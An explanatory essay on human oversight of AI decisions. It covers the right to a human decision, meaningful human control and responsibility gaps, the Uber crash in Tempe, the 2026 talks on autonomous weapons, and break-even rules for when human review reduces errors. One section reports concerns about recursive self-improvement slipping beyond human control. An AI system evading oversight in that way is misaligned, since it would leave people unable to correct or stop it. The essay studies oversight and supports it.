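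Some people will care more about the right answer than about who gives it. Schneier, in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, says that anyone would choose an AI demonstrably better than a human at diagnosing cancer, but that justice is different because it calls for judgment about what to do. This distinction sensibly limits the non-instrumental argument. A patient gains little from an attentive doctor's wrong diagnosis, but may still want a doctor to help decide whether six more months of life are worth a painful treatment.

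Huq makes a similar distinction, and would keep machines away from decisions with an ethical component. Susienka mistakenly cites Huq as an advocate of a right to a human decision, but their views are closer than their conclusions suggest. They differ mainly over decisions such as bail, which Huq treats largely as prediction. A court does have to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime, but it also has to decide how much risk justifies locking someone up, which is a moral question.

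### A right to a human decision or to a better machine

European law contains a version of the right to a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Huq points out that humans design every system and choose its data, so every system would satisfy Article 22 if any human involvement were enough. The right must therefore require a human to exercise judgment after the machine has classified the person.

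Huq finds no general justification for a right to a human decision and instead proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". Such a system must not rely on flawed training data, must meet the industry's usual performance standards, and must respect privacy, equality and fair procedure. This is broader than the statistical meaning of calibration, which is that a system is right as often as its stated confidence implies. Regulators and courts would examine the system as a whole rather than rehear individual cases.

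Huq's short Psyche essay *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives an example similar to the invented school. If wealthy parents are the ones contesting their children's low grades, and fallible officials raise grades that were correct, appeals will increase the number of errors. By contrast, a repair that removes 50 of the invented school's wrong labels helps 50 pupils, including those whose parents would never complain.

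Huq's right does little for someone when a good system makes a mistake about them. Huq accepts this and notes that criminal courts also tolerate some wrongful convictions, since they require proof beyond reasonable doubt rather than certainty. But those courts also allow appeals. It would be hard to justify telling Catherine Taylor that the background check was accurate on average when one official could correct her record. A government could grant both rights, so the practical dispute is about how to divide limited money and staff between repairing systems and hearing individual cases.

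People affected by a decision may also gain more from being able to contest it than from having an official approve it beforehand. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that research on human oversight concentrates on the judge, doctor or caseworker who uses the system, and that researchers should look more at whether the person being judged can understand, question and reshape the decision. Ji uses "illusion of opting" to describe AI-guided choices that look meaningful while people lose the ability to form and revise their own aims. The paper is mainly about people's own life choices, such as careers, and does not compare contesting a decision with having an official approve it beforehand.

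The idea still applies to the school. Checking every label would take its teachers 500 hours. If the school tells parents about the labels, teachers could spend some of that time with families who dispute one and may know something the software doesn't. Ji recommends keeping lasting records of the assumptions behind a recommendation, allowing people to revisit it, and giving them second chances when it turns out badly. Ji also warns that disadvantaged people are least able to cope with the consequences of a mistake. Because these families may also be less likely to complain, the school would have to look for errors affecting families who don't.

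### Irreversible and repeated errors

Another argument for human control is that some decisions can't be undone, so contesting them afterwards is little use. The argument is stronger when a single system makes all the decisions, because one fault can produce the same mistake in thousands of cases.

Suppose that 100 teachers each label 100 pupils a year, and that each label has an independent 2 percent chance of being wrong. The school will have about 200 wrong labels a year, usually between 170 and 230. Software with the same average could be much less predictable. If a data fault makes 2,000 labels wrong one year in every 20, and the software gets 105 wrong in each of the other years, the average is still about 200. If the school can correct labels quickly, the bad year means a lot of extra work. But if the labels determine who gets a place in a one-year support programme, many pupils may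 lose a year of support that later improvements to the software can't restore.

Repeated errors can also fall on the same group. Susienka discusses COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict reoffending. It wrongly classified Black people as likely to reoffend more often than white people, and it more often failed to identify white people who did reoffend. Its owner, Equivant, rejects many of the criticisms.

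Human errors aren't independent either, as the ethnic differences in English teachers' assessments suggest. Huq argues that bias is easier to reduce in a machine because one central correction takes effect everywhere, while thousands of officials would each have to change. A teacher who checks one label at a time may also miss that the same fault has affected 2,000 pupils. The danger of repeated error is therefore a better reason to introduce software gradually, monitor its overall results and give someone the power to stop it than to have a human approve each output.

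Prior approval makes more sense when a single action is irreversible, as in a military strike. Huq suggests that requiring a human might limit the use of lethal drones, because full automation makes each additional strike cheaper. This argument assumes only that humans slow strikes down, not that they choose targets better. In a hospital, though, a patient with a bleeding brain may die or suffer other irreversible harm while the software waits for approval.

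### When the machine is better

In 2018, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes. According to Huq, the city gave in to community pressure and returned the choice to people, who found defective pipes at a far lower rate. The instrumental argument fails here. The non-instrumental argument doesn't help much either, because whether a pipe is defective is a question of fact. Residents could reasonably demand that an official explain why one street came before another, but the city could have explained that and kept the tool.

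Bail is a harder test, because a judge decides whether a particular person goes free. Huq cites a 2016 study of domestic violence cases by Richard Berk, Susan Sorenson and Geoffrey Barnes. They estimated that letting a machine lead the decisions could cut the share of repeat offenders among released defendants from 20 to 10 percent. This estimate did not come from a trial, and other researchers doubt that anyone can reliably predict whether an individual will be violent.

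If the estimate is right, the instrumental argument favours the machine. The non-instrumental argument still applies, but more narrowly. The judge should still hear the defendant, decide how much risk justifies detention and answer for the result. The two percentages don't settle the moral question of how much risk to accept, since they don't show how many harmless people each method would keep in custody. But the judge has no good reason to replace the machine's estimate of the risk with a less accurate guess, unless the defendant presents a relevant fact that the machine missed.

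Even this limited discretion takes up judges' time, and some judges will depart from the estimate when they shouldn't. Some of the people they release will attack someone. Susienka acknowledges that judges have duties to victims too, although her argument focuses on defendants. If judges' departures eliminated the whole improvement, it is hard to see how respect for defendants could justify the additional assaults. The non-instrumental argument can justify giving up some accuracy, but it doesn't determine how much.

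### Who makes the demand in 2026

The most prominent recent demand for human control concerns AI development rather than decisions about individuals. On 30 November 2026, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" on which he wants international agreement:

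- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham hopes to secure this agreement, which he calls the "Manchester Compact", when Britain leads the G20 group of major economies in 2027. His main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human direction. The government's AI Security Institute wrote in a letter to Burnham that AI companies already use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development, but that "how far this goes is highly uncertain" (quoted in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

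Burnham's case is mostly instrumental and resembles the argument from irreversible error, because he argues that people might be unable to understand or control such systems after a tipping point. He also says that elected governments must shape AI's future, which is a claim about who has the right to decide. Someone could support all four of the statement's guardrails and still let software decide benefit claims and school placements.

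Others demand human involvement in individual decisions. The University of Oxford's *AI Bill of Human rights* describes law professor Yuval Shany's proposal for an international bill of rights, under which people could challenge mistakes and deal with humans "when it matters". Susienka wants the public to decide which cases require a human, and expects it to choose those that affect people's liberty, health and relationships.

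Doubters also differ in what they reject. US President Donald Trump told the United Nations that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) criticises requirements for human oversight, which have become central to efforts to regulate governments' use of algorithms. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may eventually give way to demands for decisions by AI. In a 2021 poll that Susienka cites, more than half of Europeans already supported replacing some legislators with AI. She suspects that division and mistrust are part of the reason, and would rather address those problems than hand more decisions to AI.

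## Meaningful human control and who is responsible

One argument for having a human make a decision is that someone has to answer for it. That person needs enough control for the blame to be fair, and philosophers, lawyers and diplomats call this "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced it in 2013. Once launched, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. The group holds that humans, rather than computers, should stay in control of decisions about lethal force and so stay morally responsible for them.

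The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude token control. An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in every attack without knowing anything about the target. In a 2016 briefing paper, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes listed what meaningful control requires. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its user should have accurate information about it, the place where it will operate and the intended result. Someone should be able to exercise judgment and intervene in time, and someone should be accountable. The list gave diplomats something to discuss, but it didn't explain why these conditions amount to control.

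### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, looked for that explanation in the philosophy of free will. They started from a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold people responsible for an action on two conditions. The process that led to the action must be able to respond to good reasons for acting differently, and it must be the person's own. A man with severe agoraphobia fails the first condition, since he may see that someone in the street needs help and still be unable to leave the house. A brainwashed person fails the second, since they act on someone else's reasons. But a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result, because they chose to rely on the coin.

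Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control:

- *Tracking:* the system must be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software or devices lie between a person and the final effect.
- *Tracing:* the system's actions must be traceable to a proper moral understanding on the part of at least one person who designs or interacts with it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, both what the system can do and that others may legitimately blame or praise them for its effects.

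Tracking depends on what the system would do if things were different. Suppose a commander uses a system to check for children near a target. It must report children if they are there and not if they aren't, and the attack must change accordingly. A good record is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies almost perfectly, but only because most of the wolves were standing in snow. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. The invented school's software would have a similar fault if it relied on absences. It would flag a pupil who had missed three weeks for a swimming competition and overlook one who came every day but understood nothing.

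Tracing extends an ordinary idea about blame. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid an accident when it happens, but is responsible because they had chosen to drink and drive. Similarly, someone may be responsible for what a machine does because of a choice they made about it months before.

### Why pressing the button is not enough

A teacher who approves every label in the school's software may satisfy neither condition. If they approve the labels unread, the labels don't respond to the teacher's reasons. If nobody has told the teacher how the software works or what it gets wrong, the teacher doesn't understand what they are approving. A system could satisfy both conditions without anyone approving individual outputs, if it responds to the right reasons and somebody understands it and accepts responsibility for it.

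The person at the button may also have little influence on the result. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory of computation to classify how much a human's input can change a result. In "trivial monitoring", the human can only accept the output or stop the system, like a driver who can take or ignore the one route that a navigation program offers. The driver has a real choice if the program offers several routes, and more influence still if it keeps asking questions whose answers can change the plan completely, for instance by leading it to suggest a train. Chiodo and colleagues prefer this last arrangement because it gives people more chances to notice problems, but it also makes the combined behaviour of human and machine harder to predict or explain. Their argument is formal, so it doesn't show how often real users notice problems.

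Engineers need something more specific than tracking and tracing. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Meaningful human control*, proposed four properties to design for:

1. People define the morally significant situations in which the system may operate, and it stays within them. The school might use its software only for pupils with at least a year of records.
2. The humans and the AI have appropriate and compatible representations of the task and of each other. This fails if the software predicts exam results but teachers think that "at risk" means trouble at home.
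3. A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system.
4. Explicit links connect the AI's actions to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. The school could record who set the threshold for flagging a pupil, and why.

The most important addition is matching responsibility to ability and authority. Tracing requires only that someone understands the system and their own role, and a person can understand a system without being able to change it. The Polish employment advisers whose managers forbade overrides may have known exactly what was wrong with a classification but had no authority to correct it.

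### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

Andreas Matthias described the "responsibility gap" in 2004. People normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does, because they can control it or at least predict its behaviour. But a machine that learns from experience may do things that neither could have predicted. It then seems unfair to blame the manufacturer or operator, and there seems to be no point in blaming the machine instead.

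In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied this reasoning to war. The programmers of an autonomous weapon may have warned that it would sometimes choose the wrong target. The officer who sends it into battle doesn't control which targets it chooses, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths it causes, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

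The argument is incomplete, because being unable to predict a particular action doesn't by itself make someone blameless. The invented school can predict that about 200 labels will be wrong, though not which ones. Parents could fairly blame it for having no way to find them. Likewise, an officer who uses a weapon without knowing how often it mistakes civilians for soldiers is responsible for taking that risk.

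Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that gaps can still occur when knowledge and responsibility belong to different people. In their example, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Nobody understands both the weapon's limits and their own moral responsibility for its use, so the weapon fails the tracing condition even though nobody meant to misuse it. The same could happen at the school if the developers knew that the software did badly with recent immigrants but the teachers, who expected to answer for the labels, didn't know this.

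An organisation can hide such a gap by naming someone to take the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, she argues, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and protects the technology and the organisation behind it, despite having had little control over what happened. Chiodo and colleagues add that this can keep a faulty AI system in use, and they want the law to avoid such "scapegoating". A school that made teachers sign 300 labels an evening would always have a name to give an angry parent, but the signature would not show whether the teacher could have caught the error.

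### The Tempe crash

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a good test of these ideas because investigators reconstructed it to a fraction of a second. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes with Uber's safety driver, or operator, behind the wheel.

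The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US federal agency, investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
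| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other"; does not predict that she will cross the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, but holds back from braking for one second and gives no alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer left |

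The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of her movement, so it repeatedly treated her as something that had just appeared. Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. If the car could no longer avoid a collision within Uber's braking limits, Uber relied on the operator rather than the software to brake hard and reduce the impact.

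Volvo's own emergency braking was off, as it always was when Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

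It is hard to see how the car satisfied the tracking condition. The most relevant reason was that a car should not hit someone crossing the road, which applies even away from a crosswalk. But the NTSB found that Uber's design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. The brakes were strong enough. Even within Uber's limits, the car could in principle have stopped if it had started braking a little over two seconds before impact, and it had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before impact.

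Having an operator in the car did not make the system satisfy tracking reliably, because it would respond to pedestrians only if one person kept concentrating on an uneventful drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do count human operators as part of the system, so Uber could argue that the operator was there to respond when the software did not. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. But Uber had done little to keep the operator attentive. Fortune (2019) reported that the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash. A camera recorded the remaining operator, but according to the NTSB, Uber rarely used its means of checking what operators did. On this trip, the operator was looking down towards the phone for 34 percent of the time that the car was moving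 on public roads.

Whether it satisfied the tracing condition depends on how strictly one reads the condition. The operator had completed Uber's three-week training, had travelled this route 73 times with the software driving, and knew that she was supposed to watch the road. She could do little a second before the crash, but her responsibility, like the drunk driver's, goes back to an earlier choice, in her case to stream a television show. Uber's managers also made earlier choices. They were in a position to find out what the software could not do, and to realise that people would hold them responsible if it killed someone.

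"In a position to understand" is a lenient test, though. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk that operators would become complacent and stop watching. If tracing requires someone who actually understood how the software and the operator could fail together, it is doubtful that anyone did. If it requires only that someone could and should have understood, Uber's managers meet the test. The lenient reading is better for assigning blame, since otherwise an organisation could escape responsibility by not asking questions, but it is worse for preventing accidents, because a manager who could have discovered a danger but didn't will not act on it.

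The operator faced a criminal charge, but Uber did not. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020, a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

She was only partly a moral crumple zone, because she could probably have prevented the death by doing her job. The NTSB, which does not assign legal fault, named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. But it also listed contributing causes: Uber's poor risk assessment, its ineffective supervision of operators, its lack of measures against complacency, Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The operator deserved some of the blame, but no one at Uber who had made the other decisions faced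 a criminal charge. Punishing her also did nothing about the one-second delay or the missing second operator. After the crash, Uber changed the software to brake as hard as its limits allowed to lessen an impact, made Volvo's emergency braking available while its own software was driving and put a second operator back in the car.

### Whose reasons count

The Tempe car did respond to some human reasons, such as the Uber engineers' wish to avoid violent braking for false alarms. Herzberg would have wanted a car that braked whenever it was unsure. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't settle such conflicts. Their definition requires only that the reasons be human and relevant, whether they belong to designers, operators, lawmakers or others. They accept the uncomfortable consequence that a weapon incapable of obeying the laws of war is under meaningful human control if a commander knowingly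 uses it for an unlawful attack and it does what the commander wants.

They reply that control is necessary for a system to be good but doesn't guarantee it, and that in this case everyone would at least know whom to prosecute. This is a reasonable answer to the question of responsibility, but it offers less to the people the system affects, because someone can firmly control a system and still use it against them. If the invented school district lowered the number of flags to save money on support, the software would follow the district's reasons perfectly. A parent who wants the software to respond to pupils' needs has to argue that those needs are the relevant reasons, and no definition of control can settle that.

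Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, finds the word "reason" ambiguous here. It can mean whatever motivates a person, such as the wish to save money, or something that counts in favour of an action, such as a pupil's need for help. Veluwenkamp argues for the second meaning. This would exclude the commander's unlawful attack, but designers would have to know which reasons are good, and the people they might ask often disagree. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest a practical solution for cars, in which a public authority sets the traffic rules and the car follows them rather than any driver's interpretation. Schools and hospitals would need a similar authority, and people who dislike its decisions would need a way to challenge them.

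### Control when no one can intervene

People don't seem to control a weapon they can't stop. Some legal scholars and philosophers, including Mary Ellen O'Connell and Peter Asaro, insist that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda disagrees, arguing that an autonomous weapon can remain under sufficient control if commanders follow proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's, before they launch it, because they will then use it only where it will behave as they intend.

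Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control doesn't require someone to be close to the action in space or time, but they don't think existing procedures are enough. A commander would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon could obey the law in a particular place, whether an enemy could tamper with its software and whether anyone could switch it off quickly. They also think current weapons can't tell a civilian from a combatant reliably enough in a changing environment, so a weapon that started attacks there without supervision would fail the tracking condition.

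The best reply to the objection is that people can sometimes control the environment instead of the machine. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists may be under meaningful control in a lane that cyclists can't enter. This works as long as the barriers hold and the designers have thought of everything important. Otherwise, someone needs to be able to stop the system, as Roff and Moyes required, or at least to stop it from acting again if it works too fast to interrupt.

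### Can anyone measure it?

Testers can check tracking by changing one fact and seeing whether the output changes as it should. The school could take old records and change a pupil's reading scores, then separately change an irrelevant detail such as the spelling of the pupil's name. If the label changes with the spelling, the software is responding to the wrong thing. Testers can examine tracing by asking the people responsible what the system gets wrong, what they would do about it and what they expect to answer for.

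Such tests don't produce a single score for control, and someone still has to decide how good the results must be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit that tracking requires a "reasonable threshold" of reliability, which will vary with the system's purpose. They expect a care robot to be more sensitive to a user's distress than a shop robot. Two inspectors could therefore agree on every test result but disagree about whether a system was under meaningful human control. That makes the phrase a poor legal standard by itself, but so is "reasonable care", which courts routinely apply with the help of precedents and expert evidence. A more serious problem is that testers can vary only the facts they think of. Uber's engineers could have run thousands of tests with pedestrians at crosswalks without learning how the car would respond to someone crossing elsewhere, as Herzberg was.

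### The weapons debate in December 2026

Governments have not adopted a binding international rule on meaningful human control. US policy has long used a different phrase. The January 2023 edition of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgment before launching a weapon and have no control over it afterwards, so this wording leaves more room for autonomy than requiring control would.

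The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and works by consensus. In 2023, its members asked a group of government experts to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group's draft, *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It would also bar countries from acquiring autonomous weapons that they can't use lawfully, except for training and for developing countermeasures.

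Human Rights Watch, in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), accepted either phrase but called for an explicit ban on weapons that inherently lack such control. It also objected that the draft no longer required a weapon's effects to be adequately predictable and traceable. A later draft, from July 2026, required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in a working paper (ICRC, 2026), linked these requirements to the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks, since people can't limit effects they can't anticipate.

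The experts met for the last time under this mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026 and adopted their final report by consensus, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Countries still disagreed about what the agreed wording meant. Türkiye stated for the record, according to a United Nations transcript, that the references to control and judgment create no new legal standard and don't require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. By then, more than 70 countries were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's work. Russia and the United States opposed new binding rules and argued that existing law was enough, according to a March Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Other countries replied that the laws of war place duties on states and people rather than machines, and that new rules must close the resulting gaps in accountability.

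The convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened on the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. At about 2 a.m., the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

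The final agreement, reached on 21 November, is to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that it contains no commitment to the binding rules that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted. Because the convention works by consensus, any member can still block such rules. Countries that want a treaty sooner may have to negotiate it elsewhere, probably without the military powers whose weapons it would most need to cover.

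## When oversight improves decisions

A person who controls an AI system and answers for everything it does can still make its decisions worse. Whether a reviewer improves those decisions depends on the reviewer's working conditions, how well they can tell right outputs from wrong ones, and how often the system is wrong.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. A person can reliably prevent harm only if some available action would prevent it and they know what that action is, can carry it out and want to. Sterz and colleagues call an overseer effective if and only if all four of these conditions hold.

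| Condition | What the overseer needs | A teacher who lacks only this |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to make a sufficient difference to the system or its effects | Spots a wrong label and changes it, but the database restores the software's label overnight |
| Epistemic access | Sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what each possible action would do | Has time, goodwill and a working override, but sees only a label and the name of a pupil they have never taught |
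| Self-control | The ability to choose any available course of action and follow through | Has read the file and means to change the label, but is so tired that they click "approve" out of habit |
| Fitting intentions | The aim of reducing risk, with proper weight for other people's interests | Knows that a flag is right but removes it because the principal counts the flags in each class |

Which of the last two conditions an overseer fails to meet affects who deserves the blame. Uber's safety driver in Tempe chose to stream a television show, which looks like a failure of intention. But Sterz and colleagues say that if watching self-driving vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the overseer lacks self-control. In that case, much of the fault lies with whoever designed the job.

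Sterz and colleagues argue that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. People's own sense of responsibility seems to depend on similar conditions. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants whose drone crashed felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash if they had not had a meaningful choice.

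One measure can support some of the conditions and undermine others. Making reviewers explain their decisions may keep them attentive. But if they have to file a report only when they override the system, some will leave a wrong output alone to avoid justifying the change. Time pressure can reduce both knowledge and power, since a reviewer with seconds to respond may not understand a warning or manage to intervene in time.

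The weakness of this account is the word "sufficient", which Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave vague because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different kinds of knowledge and power. A well-informed, rested and conscientious teacher with a working override may still change too many correct labels. One could say that this teacher's knowledge was insufficient, but the school would only know that after counting the mistakes. The four conditions help explain why a reviewer fails, but the school can't use them to find out whether one does.

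### Telling cases apart and being inclined to object

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose signal detection theory for this purpose. Psychologists use it to study how people pick out a signal from background noise. Here the signal is a wrong label. Changing a wrong label is a hit, and leaving it unchanged is a miss. Changing a correct label is a false alarm, whatever the label was. The hit rate is the share of wrong labels the teacher changes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct labels they change.

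The theory separates *sensitivity*, how well the teacher can tell wrong labels from right ones, from *response bias*, how readily the teacher objects given the same evidence. A single count of corrections would mix the two up. If two teachers are equally good at judging files, but one overrides on a hunch and the other only with firm proof, the first will have more hits and more false alarms. Training or better records might raise sensitivity, while an instruction such as "if in doubt, change it" affects only response bias.

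The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of zero means that the teacher changes right and wrong labels equally often. A teacher who catches 60 percent of the errors and wrongly changes 5 percent of the correct labels has a d′ of about 1.9.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that counting only the errors a reviewer catches is misleading, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch them all. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, therefore recommend testing people on drafts that contain both planted errors and surprising but true statements. To pass, a candidate has to correct the errors and leave the true statements alone.

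All this assumes that someone knows which outputs are wrong. Langer and colleagues point out that someone must choose a standard of fairness before anyone can identify unfair outputs. Suppose the school's software flags twice as many boys as girls. This is unfair if the standard requires equal flagging rates, but it may not be under another standard if twice as many boys later fail. Until the school chooses a standard, it can't measure how often teachers catch unfair outputs.

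### The break-even rule

Suppose the teachers at the invented school have the rates just described. They correct 60 percent of the 200 wrong labels, which leaves 80. They also change 5 percent of the 9,800 correct labels, which adds 490 errors. After the review, the school has 570 wrong labels instead of 200.

The teachers kept 95 percent of the correct labels and fixed most of the wrong ones, so they might not notice that only 120 of their 610 changes, about one in five, were improvements.

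The general rule follows from comparing what review repairs with what it spoils. If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, review reduces the number of errors only if

p·h > (1 − p)·f.

The left side is the share of all labels that reviewers correct, and the right side is the share they make wrong. At the school, 0.02 × 0.6 is 0.012, so *f* must be below 0.012 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.2 percent. Even teachers who caught every error would have to keep their false-alarm rate below about 2 percent. The rule assumes only two labels, so that changing a wrong one always corrects it. A teacher who changes a C to an A when the grade should have been a B has found an error without fixing it, so it is even harder to improve grades through review.

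These teachers could do better by objecting less often, even if they got no better at telling right labels from wrong ones. According to Peh and colleagues, when both kinds of mistake matter equally, a reviewer should object only if the evidence is at least (1 − p)/p times as likely to appear with a wrong label as with a right one. At the school, this ratio is 49. If the evidence follows bell curves of equal width, as the theory usually assumes, teachers with a d′ of 1.9 who used this threshold would catch about 27 errors and spoil about 13 correct labels, reducing the total number of wrong labels from 200 to about 186.

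That is a small improvement for 500 hours of checking, about 36 hours for each error removed. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) includes checking time in a similar calculation for AI systems that review AI drafts. In it, each lookup takes 3 minutes and each missed error wastes 10 hours. Checking every line then saves time overall only if the error rate is above 4.5 percent.

### When one kind of error is worse

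Few organisations think all errors are equally bad. When a pharmacist checks pills, as *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* notes, a false alarm may be a minor disruption, while a miss could give a patient the wrong medicine. To allow for this, one multiplies each side of the rule by the harm involved. If *M* is the harm of leaving a wrong output in place and *S* the harm of spoiling a correct one, review helps if

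p·h·M > (1 − p)·f·S.

The school's teachers correct 120 wrong labels and make 490 correct ones wrong, so review is worthwhile if leaving an error is more than about four times as bad as making a new one. This ratio also affects how strong the evidence should be before a teacher objects. If the two errors are equally bad, the evidence should be at least 49 times as likely to appear with a wrong label as with a correct one. If leaving an error is ten times as bad, 4.9 times as likely is enough.

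Missing a pupil who needs help is much worse than flagging one who doesn't, so this seems to justify the review. But teachers who can change any label will also remove some needed flags. Suppose the software's 200 errors are 100 missed pupils and 100 unneeded flags, and its correct labels are 900 needed flags and 8,900 pupils left unflagged. If teachers correct 60 percent of each kind of error and wrongly change 5 percent of each kind of correct label, the result depends on which changes the school lets them make.

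| What teachers may do | Missed pupils | Unneeded flags |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 |
| Change any label | 85 | 485 |
| Add flags but not remove them | 40 | 545 |
| Remove flags but not add them | 145 | 40 |

Letting teachers change any label prevents 15 pupils from being missed but adds 385 unneeded flags. That is worthwhile only if missing a pupil is at least 26 times as bad as an unneeded flag. If teachers can only add flags, the threshold drops to between seven and eight times. So if the school considers missing a pupil ten times as bad, it should let teachers add flags but not remove them, provided it has the staff to look into the 545 unneeded flags. Without enough staff, the unneeded flags will delay support for the pupils who need it.

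In this example, asking teachers to double-check the pupils the software has flagged is the only arrangement that leaves more pupils without help than no checking at all. Many schools would find it the most natural choice, because only 1,000 pupils are flagged.

### Better systems are harder to oversee

The break-even rule gets stricter as software improves, because there are fewer errors to find and more correct outputs to spoil. The limits below assume a hit rate of 60 percent.

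| Wrong labels in 10,000 | Errors the teachers catch | False-alarm rate must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 6.7 percent |
| 200 | 120 | 1.2 percent |
| 50 | 30 | 0.3 percent |
| 10 | 6 | 0.06 percent |

Teachers with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent would improve the results of the worst of these systems and worsen those of the other three. They would also improve a set of files in which one label in ten was wrong, which is a reason to send people only the doubtful cases.

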